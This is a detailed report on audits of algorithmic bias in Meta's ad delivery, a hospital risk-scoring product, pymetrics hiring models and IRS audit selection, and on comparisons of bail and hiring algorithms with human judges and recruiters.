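The same researchers, Imana, Korolova and Heidemann, later adapted the design to education and race in *Auditing for Racial Discrimination in the Delivery of Education Ads* (2024). They paired for-profit colleges, where 25 percent of students are black, with public colleges, where 14 percent are. All the colleges offered online degrees and none was very selective.

With neutral pictures, Meta showed the for-profit college's advert to a larger share of black users in all six comparisons, and the difference was significant in five. The gaps grew with pictures of students like those the colleges use in their own adverts. For example, the gap between Strayer University and Colorado State University rose from 7 percentage points to 11.

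In this case, the group that sees more of the adverts may be the one that is harmed. Imana and colleagues cite research in which students at for-profit colleges defaulted on their loans more often, and earned less, than comparable students elsewhere. They also tested adverts for three private universities that had faced legal scrutiny over marketing or recruitment. The audience for one of these, DeVry University, was 52 percent black, compared with 44 percent for Colorado State.

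### The settlement with Meta

In June 2022 the Justice Department sued Meta under the Fair Housing Act, which bans discrimination in housing and its advertising. The department described the case as its first under that law to challenge algorithmic discrimination. Meta settled at once. It agreed to build a system to reduce disparities in who sees housing adverts, to stop offering housing advertisers a tool that found users similar to their existing customers, and to pay a penalty of $115,054, the legal maximum according to the department's summary of the case.

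Meta calls the result the Variance Reduction System. For each advert, it calculates:

$$\text{variance} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_g |E_g - D_g|$$

Here $D_g$ is group $g$'s share of the advert's views, and $E_g$ is the group's share of all advert views by the target audience over the previous 30 days. If men received half of all those views but 90 percent of the views of one advert, the variance is ½ × (0.4 + 0.4), or 40 percent. This means that 40 percent of that advert's views would have to move from men to women for the two groups to have equal shares.

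When the variance is too high, the system raises or lowers the advert's bids to reach more of the under-served group or fewer of the other. Meta knows sex from users' profiles and estimates race from surnames and postcodes. The software that adjusts the bids does not receive any individual's sex or race, but *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) points out that, if the system works, the outcome is the same as if the software had that information.

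The settlement required the variance to be 10 percent or less for sex in 91.7 percent of housing adverts with at least 1,000 views, and for race in 81 percent of them. Meta voluntarily extended the system to adverts for jobs and credit, which have no binding targets.

### What the system achieved

To test the system from outside, Imana, Shen and colleagues bought pairs of identical adverts and labelled one of each pair as housing, which switches the system on. The adverts were for golf, a hair product, colleges, insurance and financial services, because Meta does not let advertisers run housing adverts without the label. In the 18 tests of race, every audience was within 10 percentage points of 42 percent black when the system was on, and none was when it was off. The researchers treated 42 percent as Meta's target, but they had estimated it by averaging the audiences of the adverts that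 ran with the system on, so those audiences were likely to be close to it. The test is still good evidence that the system made the audiences of very different adverts more alike. The system had less to correct for sex, where the variance was already below 5 percent in 15 of 18 tests.

The job or credit label changed the audience much less than the housing label did. The hair product advert's audience was 60 to 65 percent black without the system, 55 to 60 percent black with the job or credit label, and 43 to 44 percent black with the housing label. These figures come from one advert tested on three audiences, but they suggest that Meta applied the system more weakly where no court required it.

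The system reduced variance, but on average adverts reached 10 percent fewer people with it on, and the price of reaching each thousand rose by 12 percent. In four of six comparisons for the hair product advert, both groups saw less of it. A platform can meet the settlement's targets in this way because they are based on each group's share of views, not on how many people see the advert. For example, an advert that 100 men see once each and one woman sees 100 times has a variance of zero.

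Imana and colleagues split the budget equally between separate campaigns for black men, black women, white men and white women. In most comparisons, this reached more people in every group than Meta's system did for the same money. Platforms forbid employers and landlords to choose audiences by race or sex, so they can't do this themselves, but Meta could do it for them.

Public agencies with other kinds of adverts have more freedom. *Into the Unknown* (Corpus and Koenecke, 2026) describes work with a US state agency whose Google adverts offered help to people starting businesses. The agency wanted to reach men and women equally, but Google delivered the adverts disproportionately to users it labelled male. Splitting the budget by sex reduced the skew. The researchers also had to include users whose sex Google could not infer, because targeting only users labelled male or female would have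 excluded them.

Court oversight of Meta was due to last until June 27, 2026, according to the Justice Department. In December 2025, the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc* still listed the case as ongoing. Unless the court extended the term, the settlement no longer requires Meta to run the system.

### Whether delivery follows users' interests

Platforms say they show people the adverts most relevant to them, and a skewed audience might reflect what different groups like. Ali and colleagues found that an advert for country albums reached an audience that was 80 percent white, while one for hip-hop albums reached an audience that was 13 percent white, a difference few people would call discrimination. Corpus and Koenecke add that if one group does respond more often, forcing equal audience shares lowers an advert's performance even when the platform's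 predictions are perfect.

The objection is plausible for much of the skew, including the Instacart result. Equally qualified men and women may not be equally interested in a job, and women may prefer delivering groceries to delivering pizza. However, Ali and colleagues showed that Facebook acts on a guess about users' interest before they have reacted to an advert. They took pictures stereotypically appealing to men or to women and made them 98 percent transparent, so users saw only a white square. Across all US users, the adverts with invisible "male" pictures still reached an audience about 58 percent male, compared with 44 percent for the "female" ones. Users could not have responded to pictures they couldn't see, so Facebook's software must have classified the images and chosen the audience accordingly.

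Such guesses may be right on average, since the platform can learn from how people responded to earlier adverts. But delivery can also fail to match users' interests. In an earlier experiment that Ali and colleagues describe, adverts for careers in science and technology reached more men than women, although women who saw them were more likely to click. The adverts probably reached fewer women because women cost more to advertise to.

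Even an accurate estimate of a group's average interest is a poor reason to withhold a job advert from its members. A woman who wants to work in a lumber yard loses the opportunity because other women are less interested, and she can't know what she missed. She could buy a magazine aimed at men, but she can't browse the adverts that Facebook shows them. The argument for targeting adverts by average interest is therefore much stronger for albums than for jobs and housing, where the law protects access.

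### What outsiders cannot see

Auditors using these methods count who saw an advert, not who applied or got the job. A skewed audience matters less if the people who missed the advert heard about the job elsewhere. The samples of adverts are also small, and Ali and colleagues caution that other lumber adverts might reach different audiences from the ones they ran.

The auditors' information about race and sex is also indirect. Voter lists omit unregistered people, and the researchers compared only black people with white people and men with women. About 10 percent of the views in Ali and colleagues' racial tests came from outside the chosen regions, so the researchers could not assign them to a group. LinkedIn hides viewers' locations in counties with two or fewer viewers, so more than 40 percent of the views in the Domino's and Instacart test had no known sex.

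Auditors also depend on advertiser features that platforms can withdraw. If Meta stopped accepting uploaded lists or reporting views by region, auditors could no longer infer race in this way and would have to rely on what Meta chose to disclose. Guidehouse, the official reviewer of the settlement, largely did so. Meta paid the firm, which recalculated the variance from totals that Meta supplied. Guidehouse had no access to Meta's internal data and ran no test adverts of its own.

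## Company and government records: who is selected in practice

A few companies and agencies have shared records of what happened to the real people assessed by the systems they use. Some of these records also show whether the system selected the right people.

### A health programme that predicted cost instead of need

US health systems run programmes that give patients with complex illnesses extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. These programmes are expensive, so health systems use commercial software to choose the patients. Such software scores about 200 million Americans a year, according to industry estimates. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one widely used product at a large academic hospital, using data on 6,079 black and 43,539 white patients from 2013 to 2015.

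The software calculated a risk score from each patient's insurance claims for the previous year. The data included age, sex, diagnoses, medicines and costs, but not race. The hospital automatically identified patients with scores in the top 3 percent for enrolment in the programme. It referred the other patients above the 55th percentile to their own doctors, who considered whether to enrol them.

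Obermeyer and colleagues had the software's inputs, its scores and the patients' later medical records, so they could trace the bias in three steps:

1. They compared the health of black and white patients with the same score. At the cut-off for automatic identification, black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic illnesses and white patients had 3.8. Laboratory tests and blood pressure readings agreed. At the same score, black patients had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia.
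2. They compared the costs of patients with the same score, which were nearly equal. In the top 5 percent of scores, costs in the following year averaged $35,541 for black patients and $34,059 for white patients. The scores were therefore roughly calibrated to cost, which is what the developer had trained the model to predict.
3. They compared the costs of equally ill patients. With the same number of chronic illnesses, black patients cost $1,801 less per year.

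This is label bias. The model predicted costs well, but less money was spent on black patients than on equally ill white patients, so predicted cost understated how ill black patients were.

All the patients had insurance, so lack of coverage does not explain the difference in spending. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that poorer patients may have trouble getting transport or time off work, and that some black patients distrust the health system. They cite an experiment in which black patients accepted more preventive care when researchers randomly assigned them a black doctor. The type of spending also differed. Black patients had lower costs for surgery and specialists, and higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis.

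An auditor who had checked only the second step would have approved the software. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* (2026) argues that the software would also have passed a conventional validity test, because cost is well measured and predictable. The fault appears only when someone compares the scores with a separate measure of illness.

### How much the choice of target matters

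To estimate the effect on patients, Obermeyer and colleagues simulated replacing white patients above the cut-off with sicker black patients below it until black and white patients at the cut-off were equally ill. This raised the black share of the selected group from 17.7 to 46.5 percent.

The second figure is widely quoted, but a real model would not achieve it. The simulation used illnesses recorded after the software had scored the patients, and a real model would not have that data when scoring them. The simulation also made swaps in only one direction, so it never brought in a sick white patient from below the cut-off.

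Three new models give a more realistic estimate. The researchers trained them on the hospital's data in the same way, except that each predicted a different outcome. The table shows the share of all patients' costs and illnesses accounted for by the 3 percent of patients each model ranked highest. "Avoidable costs" are those from emergency visits and hospital stays.

| Outcome the model predicts | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic illnesses | Black share of top 3 percent |
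|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic illnesses | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Training the model to predict illness instead of cost nearly doubled the share of selected patients who were black, even though none of the models used race. The model trained on illness was better at identifying ill patients but worse at identifying those with high costs.

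The developer could reply that predicting cost was reasonable because the programme was partly meant to save money. Obermeyer and colleagues agree that the choice was reasonable and note that it was standard across the industry. But they also say that these programmes do not reduce costs overall and work mainly by preventing the crises that put people in hospital. Avoidable costs would fit that purpose better than total costs, and the model that predicted avoidable costs selected one and a half times as many black patients as the model that predicted total costs.

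Doctors corrected little of the bias. Of the patients enrolled in the programme, 19.2 percent were black. If the hospital had chosen at random among patients with similar scores, the share would have been 18.3 percent, a difference that could be due to chance. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health from the same score bands would have raised the share to 26.9 percent.

The software's manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients nationwide and confirmed the problem. By its measure, black patients had 48,772 more active chronic illnesses than white patients with the same scores. When the company and the researchers changed the target to a mixture of predicted health and predicted cost, the excess fell 84 percent, to 7,758.

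That was a test result, and in 2019 a corrected product was planned but not yet released. Obermeyer and colleagues did not name the product or its maker, so outsiders cannot easily check what hospitals use now. Eight of the largest US health insurers declined to comment on the study, according to Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*. *Evaluating Algorithmic Bias in 30-Day Hospital Readmission Models* (2024) noted that researchers still had no agreed quantitative method for routinely checking health models in use.

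### Four million job applications

The largest set of hiring records comes from pymetrics, a company that scored job applicants on how they played online games. Bommasani and colleagues analysed 4,197,168 applications from 3.4 million people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers, made between December 2018 and December 2022.

With all applications pooled, the models recommended 58.3 percent of white applicants, 56.8 percent of Hispanic applicants, 53.3 percent of Asian applicants and 52.5 percent of black applicants. The impact ratio for black applicants was 52.5/58.3, or 0.90, which passes the four-fifths rule. Pymetrics researchers had published a similar pooled analysis and found no disparity large enough to prompt scrutiny.

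Bommasani and colleagues then tested each position separately, leaving out those with fewer than 30 applicants who had reported their race.

| Group | Positions tested | Positions with adverse impact | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 772 | 82 | 10.6% |
| Asian | 883 | 47 | 5.3% |
| Hispanic | 748 | 6 | 0.8% |
| White | 877 | 4 | 0.5% |

These counts are corrected for the large number of tests, so that at most 5 percent of the flagged positions are expected to be false alarms. Without the correction, 136 positions would show adverse impact against black applicants instead of 82.

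Another source of false alarms is that the method compares each group with whichever group has the highest selection rate, and the highest of several rates is often high partly by luck. But the method flagged adverse impact against white applicants in only four positions, so this is unlikely to explain most of the 82. The disparities by sex were much smaller, with adverse impact against women in 17 positions and against men in one.

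### What the 26 percent figure means

The 82 positions received 39,986 applications from black applicants, or 25.9 percent of all applications black applicants submitted. Fewer than a quarter of the positions received 80 percent of those applications.

The 26 percent figure counts every application to the 82 positions, including the many that the models recommended. Readers can easily mistake it for the share of black applicants whom the software screened out because of bias. The headline of an article by Lichtenberg (2026), *Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds ‘clear racial disparities’*, continues "over 25% of Black applicants tainted by bias", although Lichtenberg explains the figure correctly in the article itself.

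The number of recommendations that black applicants missed is a better measure of the harm. If the models for those 82 positions had recommended black applicants at the same rate as the most selected group, another 11,513 of their applications would have gone forward, or about 29 percent of their applications to those positions and about 7 percent of all their applications. The shortfall for Asian applicants was larger in number (29,320) but smaller as a share of their applications (about 4 percent).

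The researchers' own summary, Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026), also wrongly gives 26 percent as the share of black applicants who applied to such positions. That is the share of their applications. The share of applicants is 30.7 percent, and the two differ because some people applied to several positions. The summary also includes the claim that the tools "increase racial bias", but the study did not measure how those employers would have chosen without the software.

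The records also end with the software's recommendation, so they do not show who got the job. Most applicants had no race on file, so Bommasani and colleagues had to exclude positions with too little data, which they think made them undercount adverse impact. That is plausible, but the rates could also be too high or too low if people who report their race differ from those who don't. Many applicants lived outside the United States, and London was the most common city. For jobs abroad, the four-fifths rule is a convenient benchmark but may have no legal force.

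### How pooling hides a disparity

Selection rates pooled across jobs can look equal even when the rates for each group differ in every job. For example, a hypothetical vendor might screen applicants for two jobs, each with 100 black and 100 white applicants.

| Job | Black applicants recommended | White applicants recommended | Impact ratio | Group with the lower rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse | 80 | 60 | 0.75 | White |
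| Finance | 30 | 50 | 0.60 | Black |
| Both jobs pooled | 110 of 200 | 110 of 200 | 1.00 | Neither |

Both gaps are statistically significant, with $z$ at about 3.1 for the warehouse job and 2.9 for the finance job. The vendor's software therefore has adverse impact on white applicants for the warehouse job and on black applicants for the finance job, even though the pooled impact ratio is exactly 1. The higher selection rate for black applicants at the warehouse does not help a black applicant who is rejected for the finance job.

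Pooling can also create a disparity that no employer caused. Suppose the software recommends 80 percent of warehouse applicants and 40 percent of finance applicants in each racial group. If 150 white people apply to the warehouse and 50 to finance, it recommends 140 of the 200. If 50 black people apply to the warehouse and 150 to finance, it recommends 100 of the 200. The pooled impact ratio is 0.71, which breaks the four-fifths rule.

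US guidelines avoid both errors by measuring adverse impact separately for each job. They were written for single employers, but Bommasani and colleagues argue that the same approach should apply to a vendor that serves many. New York City's rules for hiring audits appear to permit pooling.

In the pymetrics data, pooling probably hid the disparities less dramatically than in the warehouse example. Only four positions had adverse impact against white applicants, so there were few large opposite disparities to cancel out the 82, but the many positions with small gaps or none diluted them. Pooling even similar jobs had this effect. For computing and mathematical jobs, the combined impact ratio for black applicants was 0.81, just above the threshold, but 8 of the 48 positions tested had adverse impact.

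### Rejection by every employer

When many employers use one vendor, the same person may also fail every screening. Bommasani and colleagues call this systemic rejection. It can happen to someone of any race, so an audit that compares groups would miss it.

Some rejections everywhere are to be expected by chance. If $k$ positions make independent decisions and have selection rates $s_1$ to $s_k$, the chance that an applicant fails at all of them is:

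$$P(\text{rejected everywhere}) = (1-s_1)(1-s_2)\cdots(1-s_k)$$

If three employers each reject 40 percent of applicants independently, an applicant has a 6.4 percent chance of being rejected by all three. If all three use the same model and cut-off, the chance is 40 percent, because they make the same decision about each applicant.

More than 500,000 people in the pymetrics data applied to several positions. Of those who applied to four, 10 percent were recommended for none. If each position had rejected applicants independently at the average rate of 41.8 percent, about 3 percent would have been recommended for none. Bommasani and colleagues calculated the rate expected from independent decisions more carefully, using each position's own rejection rate, and found that the observed rate was higher for every number of applications. They also report that 4 percent of people who applied to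 ten positions were recommended for none, but only 522 people applied to ten, so that is about 20 people.

In rare cases, the cause was one of the 42 models that more than one company used. More often, the companies used different models that relied on the same data. Pymetrics stored each applicant's game results and reused them for any application in the next 330 days. Someone who played badly once would therefore have the same results at every pymetrics employer they applied to in that period, and models that weighted traits similarly would tend to reject them.

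Bommasani and colleagues reanalysed the 83,000 fictitious applications that Kline and colleagues had sent to 108 large companies, to find out what happens without a shared vendor. They treated applications with the same name and personal characteristics as coming from one person. The share of applicants rejected everywhere they applied almost exactly matched the rate expected if each company decided independently. Stanford HAI presents the contrast as a sign that market concentration among a few vendors matters.

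The contrast is weaker evidence than it seems. Kline and colleagues designed their fictitious applicants to be equally appealing, whereas real applicants differ in ability. Several employers will reject the same weak applicants even if each decides alone, so the share of applicants rejected everywhere will exceed the baseline. Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that they had no measure of applicants' quality and that this affects their result on systemic rejection. A fairer comparison would follow real people who applied to employers with unrelated screening methods.

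The researchers also tested whether any applicant was rejected by every model. Pymetrics was able to score 939 of a random sample of 1,000 applicants with 495 of its models, and each of the 939 was recommended by at least 52 models. People apply to far fewer than 495 jobs, so the researchers also limited each person to models that shared applicants with the ones they had actually faced. Under that limit, a person needed 25 applications to bring the risk of being rejected every time below 0.1 percent, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent.

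Whatever caused the excess in the pymetrics data, applicants have more trouble getting past a mistaken assessment when employers share a vendor. When employers judge separately, a capable applicant whom one of them misjudges may succeed with another. If they all rely on the same test, the same mistake counts against the applicant at each one. This could affect many people, since more than 60 of the 100 largest US companies used a single vendor, HireVue, in 2023.

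### Whom the US tax authority checks

The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) uses software to choose which tax returns to audit for errors or fraud. An audit can seriously burden a poor household, because the IRS usually holds back the tax refund until the audit is over. In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2024) studied about 148 million returns and 780,000 audits, mainly for the tax year 2014.

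The IRS does not record race, so the researchers estimated each taxpayer's probability of being black from their first name, surname and neighbourhood. They then estimated the gap in audit rates in two ways:

- The first method splits each person between the groups. Someone with a 70 percent probability counts as 0.7 of a black taxpayer and 0.3 of a non-black one. This blurs the groups together, so it tends to understate the gap.
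- The second method fits a line through the audit rates of people with different probabilities, and uses it to predict the rates at 0 and 100 percent. It tends to overstate the gap, because people in mostly black neighbourhoods may face more audits whatever their own race.

The true gap should lie between the two results. Elzayn and colleagues checked this with records from North Carolina and six other states in which people had stated their race. They estimated that the IRS audited black taxpayers 2.9 to 4.7 times as often as others, a gap of 0.81 to 1.34 percentage points. That is large given that the IRS audited about 0.5 percent of all taxpayers.

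Most of the gap arose among people who claimed the Earned Income Tax Credit, a payment to workers on low and moderate incomes. KSL's *IRS acts to address wide disparity in audit rates between Black taxpayers* reports that Black taxpayers made 21 percent of the claims but faced 43 percent of the audits. The gap was greatest for unmarried men who claimed dependants. Among people who did not claim the credit, it was less than 0.2 percentage points.

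### Whether black taxpayers owed more

One possible explanation is that black claimants understated their taxes more often. Ordinary audit results cannot show whether this is true, because the IRS finds errors only on the returns it checks. But the IRS also audits a random sample of taxpayers almost line by line for research. Elzayn and colleagues could use those results to estimate how much tax people in each group had failed to report, including people the selection software would not have chosen.

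Black claimants tended to underreport more, but the IRS audited them at a higher rate than other claimants at every level of underreporting.

The researchers then simulated other ways to choose the same number of returns to audit. In some simulations, they ranked the returns by the errors that the random audits had found, which the IRS could not know in advance. In others, they ranked them by the predictions of a model that used information the IRS has.

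| How the audits are chosen | Black claimants audited | Other claimants audited |
|---|---|---|
| Actual IRS selection | 3.00% | 1.04% |
| Predicted overclaiming of credits | 2.84% | 1.09% |
| Actual overclaiming of credits | 2.31% | 1.23% |
| Predicted total underreporting | 0.45% | 1.71% |
| Actual total underreporting | 0.74% | 1.63% |

The direction of the gap depends on what the IRS looks for. Its main selection program for these taxpayers looks for people who claim credits they are not entitled to, often because a child does not meet the rules. Black claimants had larger errors of this kind on average. The biggest underreporters, who were disproportionately non-Black, had substantial business income and hid so much of it that they appeared to qualify for the credit. A program that looked for all unpaid tax would find more of them.

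Prediction errors were probably a second, smaller cause of the gap. The table shows that even if the IRS had known exactly who overclaimed credits, it would have audited black claimants 1.9 times as often as others. In practice it audited them 2.9 times as often.

Missing data may explain some of those errors. The IRS relies partly on records that link children to their parents to check whether a child qualifies. *The IRS Reduced Earned Income Tax Credit Examinations in Fiscal Year 2024* (2025), by the Treasury's inspector general for tax (TIGTA), says that these records lack Social Security numbers more often for black and Hispanic fathers than for white fathers. The IRS told TIGTA that this had probably raised the audit rate for black taxpayers. The U.S. Treasury's *Letter from the Audit Disparities Fairness Tax Administration Subcommittee* (2024) also cites outdated models as a cause.

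The way the IRS measured its success may have hidden the problem. It aimed for a low share of audits that ended with no change to the tax owed. GAO's *Tax Enforcement* (2024), a review by Congress's audit office, found that the IRS also counted an audit as a success when the taxpayer failed to answer its letters. IRS research suggests that black taxpayers are less likely to reply. Since the agency used past results to plan new audits, it could have kept choosing people who do not answer letters instead of people who owe tax. GAO also found that some of the software's risk scores differed by sex and dated from 2001.

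In the IRS's defence, credit claims are simple to check by post, while audits of business income cost more. Elzayn and colleagues accept that their alternative would raise the cost per audit, but estimate that it would also uncover more unpaid tax. The IRS did not claim that the gap was justified, and its officials told TIGTA that people with similar levels of noncompliance should face a similar risk of audit, a standard the agency's own selections had failed to meet.

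### What the tax authority changed

The IRS publicly acknowledged the disparity in 2023. The next fiscal year, its division for these taxpayers cut audits of the credit by 53 percent, from 183,607 to 86,521. This spared many black taxpayers an audit, but fewer audits alone would not change their share of those that remained. Halving every group's audit rate, for example, leaves the ratio between the groups the same.

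The agency therefore also introduced a new scoring model and began work on two others, one of which looks for false business expenses, as the research had suggested. But TIGTA found in May 2025 that the IRS had no results yet and had set no target for reducing the disparity. The IRS agreed to monitor the demographics of its selections every year. All six of GAO's recommendations were still open when the IRS last reported on them in January 2025.

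Monitoring will continue to depend on estimates of race. The IRS could ask taxpayers to volunteer their race, but Daniel Ho, one of the researchers, told Bloomberg Government that response rates had plummeted at some agencies that did so (*IRS Purge of Bias in Low-Income Audits Threatened by GOP Cuts*).

### Whether the disparities are justified

Critics of bias research object that a disparity is not discrimination if the groups differ in whatever the decision is supposed to depend on. To test this, a researcher needs a measure of that quality that does not come from the algorithm. The hospital's records provided one by showing how ill each patient was, and the random tax audits provided another. In both cases, people who scored the same on the measure were treated differently depending on their group, so the objection fails for at least part of the disparity.

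The objection is much harder to dismiss in the case of pymetrics. Bommasani and colleagues did not know how well any applicant would have done the job, how well the models picked out good employees, or whether pymetrics had passed over an equally useful model with less effect on black applicants. Their figures could therefore support only the first step of a disparate impact case. The 82 positions are good grounds for an investigation but do not prove that anyone broke the law.

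There is also little reason to assume that the models were valid. Pymetrics had trained them to recognise an employer's current staff, not to tell good employees from poor ones. Such models could favour a way of playing the games that is common among the staff but useless in the job.

An employer could test whether the software's scores predict job performance by copying the IRS's random audits. It could ignore the software's advice for a small random share of applicants, consider them in the usual way, and later compare the performance of those it hired with that of the hires the software recommended. If the applicants whom the software would have rejected did just as well, the employer would have little basis for defending the disparity. If they did worse, and the scores predicted performance equally well in each group, the employer would have the evidence of job-relatedness that is missing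 from the pymetrics records.

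## Comparisons with human decision makers

The pymetrics records show how the software treated applicants, but not how the employers' own recruiters would have treated the same people. Defenders of algorithms think this is the comparison that matters, because an employer who abandons a biased tool goes back to relying on managers, and applicants are worse off if the managers are more biased than the tool.

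The economist Sendhil Mullainathan co-wrote both the 2004 experiment with names on résumés and the study of the health programme that predicted cost, and he compares them in *Biased Algorithms Are Easier to Fix Than Biased People* (2019). The résumé experiment took months of faxing fictitious applications and waiting for employers to call, and the average gap it found did not prove that any particular firm was at fault. With the health software, researchers could check what it would do with each patient, hundreds of thousands of times. The software was also easier to fix. The researchers built a prototype without the bias and offered health systems free help, which many accepted, whereas training people to overcome implicit bias has a modest effect at best. In *Keeping Algorithms Fair*, published in Communications of the ACM, Mullainathan says that each discovery of a biased algorithm should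 make us worry even more about human decisions.

Kleinberg, Ludwig and Mullainathan developed the argument with the law professor Cass Sunstein in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms*. They add that a designer must specify exactly what an algorithm should predict, which exposes trade-offs that a human decision maker can leave vague.

The claim that algorithms are easier to inspect holds only for people with the kind of access the health researchers had, which is rare in hiring. For *Mitigating Bias in Algorithmic Hiring* (2019), Raghavan, Barocas and colleagues searched the websites of 18 companies that sold algorithmic assessments of job applicants. Fifteen made some statement about bias or legal compliance, but only five mentioned any evidence that their assessments worked, and two of those only claimed to have it. The companies generally kept their models private.

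Mullainathan accepts much of this. His case depends on "proper regulation", which he said the United States lacked. He wanted companies to preserve the data used to build and test their algorithms, and he wanted a well-funded agency with trained auditors to examine that data.

### The New York bail simulation

Bail is a good test of the claim that people decide worse than algorithms, because a judge has to predict what a defendant will do if released. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues used records of about 758,000 people arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013. They trained a model to predict misconduct from each defendant's current charges and criminal history, then compared release decisions based on its predictions with the judges' decisions.

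The difficulty is that the records contain no outcomes for the defendants whom the judges jailed, some of whom the model would release.

The researchers avoided part of this problem by using differences between judges. The courts assign judges by rota, so lenient and strict judges see similar defendants. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two judges each see 1,000 people. The lenient judge releases 900, of whom 270 miss a court hearing. The strict judge releases 800, of whom 220 miss one. The researchers take the 900 people the lenient judge released and have the model choose 100 of them to jail. If 80 of those 100 had missed a hearing, then 190 of the remaining 800 missed one. The model would have jailed as many people as the strict judge, with 30 fewer missed hearings. The researchers can make this comparison because the records contain the outcome for everyone either judge released.

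This method cannot evaluate releasing defendants whom even the lenient judges jailed. For their citywide estimates, the researchers had to assume that jailed defendants would have behaved much like released defendants with similar records. The assumption fails if judges notice warning signs that are missing from the files, though the comparisons between judges suggested this was not a large problem.

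In the simulation, the model could cut crime, measured as missed court hearings, by up to 24.7 percent without jailing more people, or cut jailing by up to 41.9 percent without increasing crime. The researchers also found simulated reductions in every category of crime, including violent crime. The judges had released nearly half of the defendants whom the model ranked in the riskiest 1 percent.

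Other work supports the finding that judges predict poorly. The economist Ashesh Rambachan estimated that at least 20 percent of New York City judges make systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct, according to Courthouse News.

### Whether the bail algorithm was fairer

Kleinberg and colleagues also reported that the model could achieve these gains while reducing racial disparities. They measured disparity by the share of jailed people who were black or Hispanic. That share can fall even if the model treats equally risky people differently.

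In *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms*, Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2020) tested for that kind of unequal treatment. They built a similar model from 595,186 New York cases, without giving it defendants' race, and set it to release 73 percent of defendants, as the judges had. They then estimated how often it would release white and black defendants, both among those who would miss court or be rearrested if released and among those who would not.

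To estimate how many defendants would commit misconduct if everyone were released, including those who were jailed, researchers compared misconduct rates among defendants released by 268 judges and extended the trend to a judge who releases everyone. For example, if 34 percent of released black defendants commit misconduct under judges who release 70 percent of them, and 39 percent do so under judges who release 85 percent, a straight line gives 44 percent for a judge who releases all of them. The researchers' estimates were 43.6 percent for black defendants and 34.6 percent for white defendants.

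The same method gave the share of all defendants who would both be released by the model and commit misconduct. For white defendants, this share was 22.6 percent. Since 34.6 percent of white defendants would commit misconduct, the model would release 65 percent of that group (0.226/0.346). The other figures below follow from the published estimates in a similar way.

| | White defendants | Black defendants |
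|---|---|---|
| Share released, among those who would commit misconduct | 65% | 49% |
| Share released, among those who would not | 85% | 83% |
| Share who would commit misconduct, among those released | 29% | 31% |

The model favoured white defendants by 7.9 percentage points, averaged over those who would go on to commit misconduct and those who would not. Most of the gap came from its greater leniency towards white defendants who would commit misconduct. It treated black and white defendants who would not commit misconduct almost alike.

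In *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions* (2020), the same three economists applied the measure to the judges' actual decisions and found a gap of 4.2 points. On this evidence, the algorithm's gap was nearly twice as large as the judges'.

But a judge can have a small gap on this measure without judging risk well. A judge who released 73 percent of defendants by lottery would have no gap, because the lottery would ignore risk. The judges' gap may be smaller partly because their decisions were less closely related to risk. The measure also averages differences in error rates, which can arise even under a single cut-off. The figures in the last row of the table are nearly equal, as were similar figures for COMPAS.

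The New York studies support the claim that an algorithm can predict misconduct better than judges, but they do not show that it is fairer in general. That depends on whether one compares the jail population, the treatment of people with the same later conduct, or the reliability of the prediction.

Arnold and colleagues also give a reason to think human decisions can be improved. By their most conservative estimate, 87 percent of the judges discriminated against black defendants, and stricter judges did so more. In simulations, setting release quotas by race for the most discriminatory judges reduced average discrimination by 36 percent, and quotas for all judges almost eliminated it. Such quotas would face legal objections, but the result shows that a court can use its records to find and correct unequal treatment by people as well as by software.

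### Choosing whom to interview and hire

Employers can compare software with managers more directly by letting each choose some of the applicants. The economists Mitchell Hoffman, Lisa Kahn and Danielle Li studied 15 firms that introduced a job test for low-skilled service workers. The test rated each applicant green, yellow or red, but managers could overrule it. After the firms adopted the test, new hires stayed about 15 percent longer.

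Among managers with similar applicants to choose from, those who more often passed over applicants the test rated green for lower-rated ones hired workers who left sooner. If managers had overruled the test because they knew something useful about an applicant, their exceptions should have produced better hires. The result suggests that many exceptions reflected mistakes or bias, although the study did not show that any bias was racial or sexual.

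Bo Cowgill, an economist at Columbia University, ran an experiment on how a company screened résumés for skilled technical jobs. Cowgill trained a model on the company's past decisions and randomly gave some of the applicants it approved an automatic interview, while human screeners handled the others as usual. The candidates the model chose were 14 percent more likely to pass their interviews and receive an offer, and 18 percent more likely to accept one. They were also more productive once hired. The gains came largely from unconventional candidates, such as people without a referral or a degree from an elite college.

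According to Cowgill, a model trained on biased hiring decisions could correct them because human screeners are inconsistent. If they usually reject graduates of little-known colleges but occasionally interview one on a whim, the records include how those few did, and the model can learn that they often succeed. If the screeners reject every such graduate, the model has no such examples to learn from and will repeat the bias. The same method could therefore reduce discrimination at one company and preserve it at another, depending on how consistently their screeners discriminate.

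Danielle Li, Lindsey Raymond and Peter Bergman designed an algorithm to address the missing information. They used past applications for professional jobs at a large US company to simulate whom different algorithms would have interviewed. An ordinary algorithm picks the applicants with the highest predicted chance of being hired. Theirs added a bonus for uncertainty:

$$\text{score} = \text{predicted chance of being hired} + \text{uncertainty bonus}$$

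Suppose one applicant resembles hundreds of earlier ones and has a predicted chance of 12 percent, plus a bonus of 1 point because the estimate is reliable. Another has an unusual background and a predicted chance of 10 percent, plus a bonus of 5 points. The second applicant scores higher, with 15 points to 13. The company learns from the result, and if such applicants do badly, their predicted chance and bonus both shrink.

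Both algorithms chose applicants who were more likely to be hired than those the company's recruiters had chosen. But the ordinary algorithm selected far fewer black and Hispanic applicants than the recruiters did, while the one with the bonus selected more. Both used the same records, so the choice of algorithm determined whether replacing the recruiters would help or harm those groups. However, the measure of quality was the company's own hiring decision, which any bias among its interviewers would have affected.

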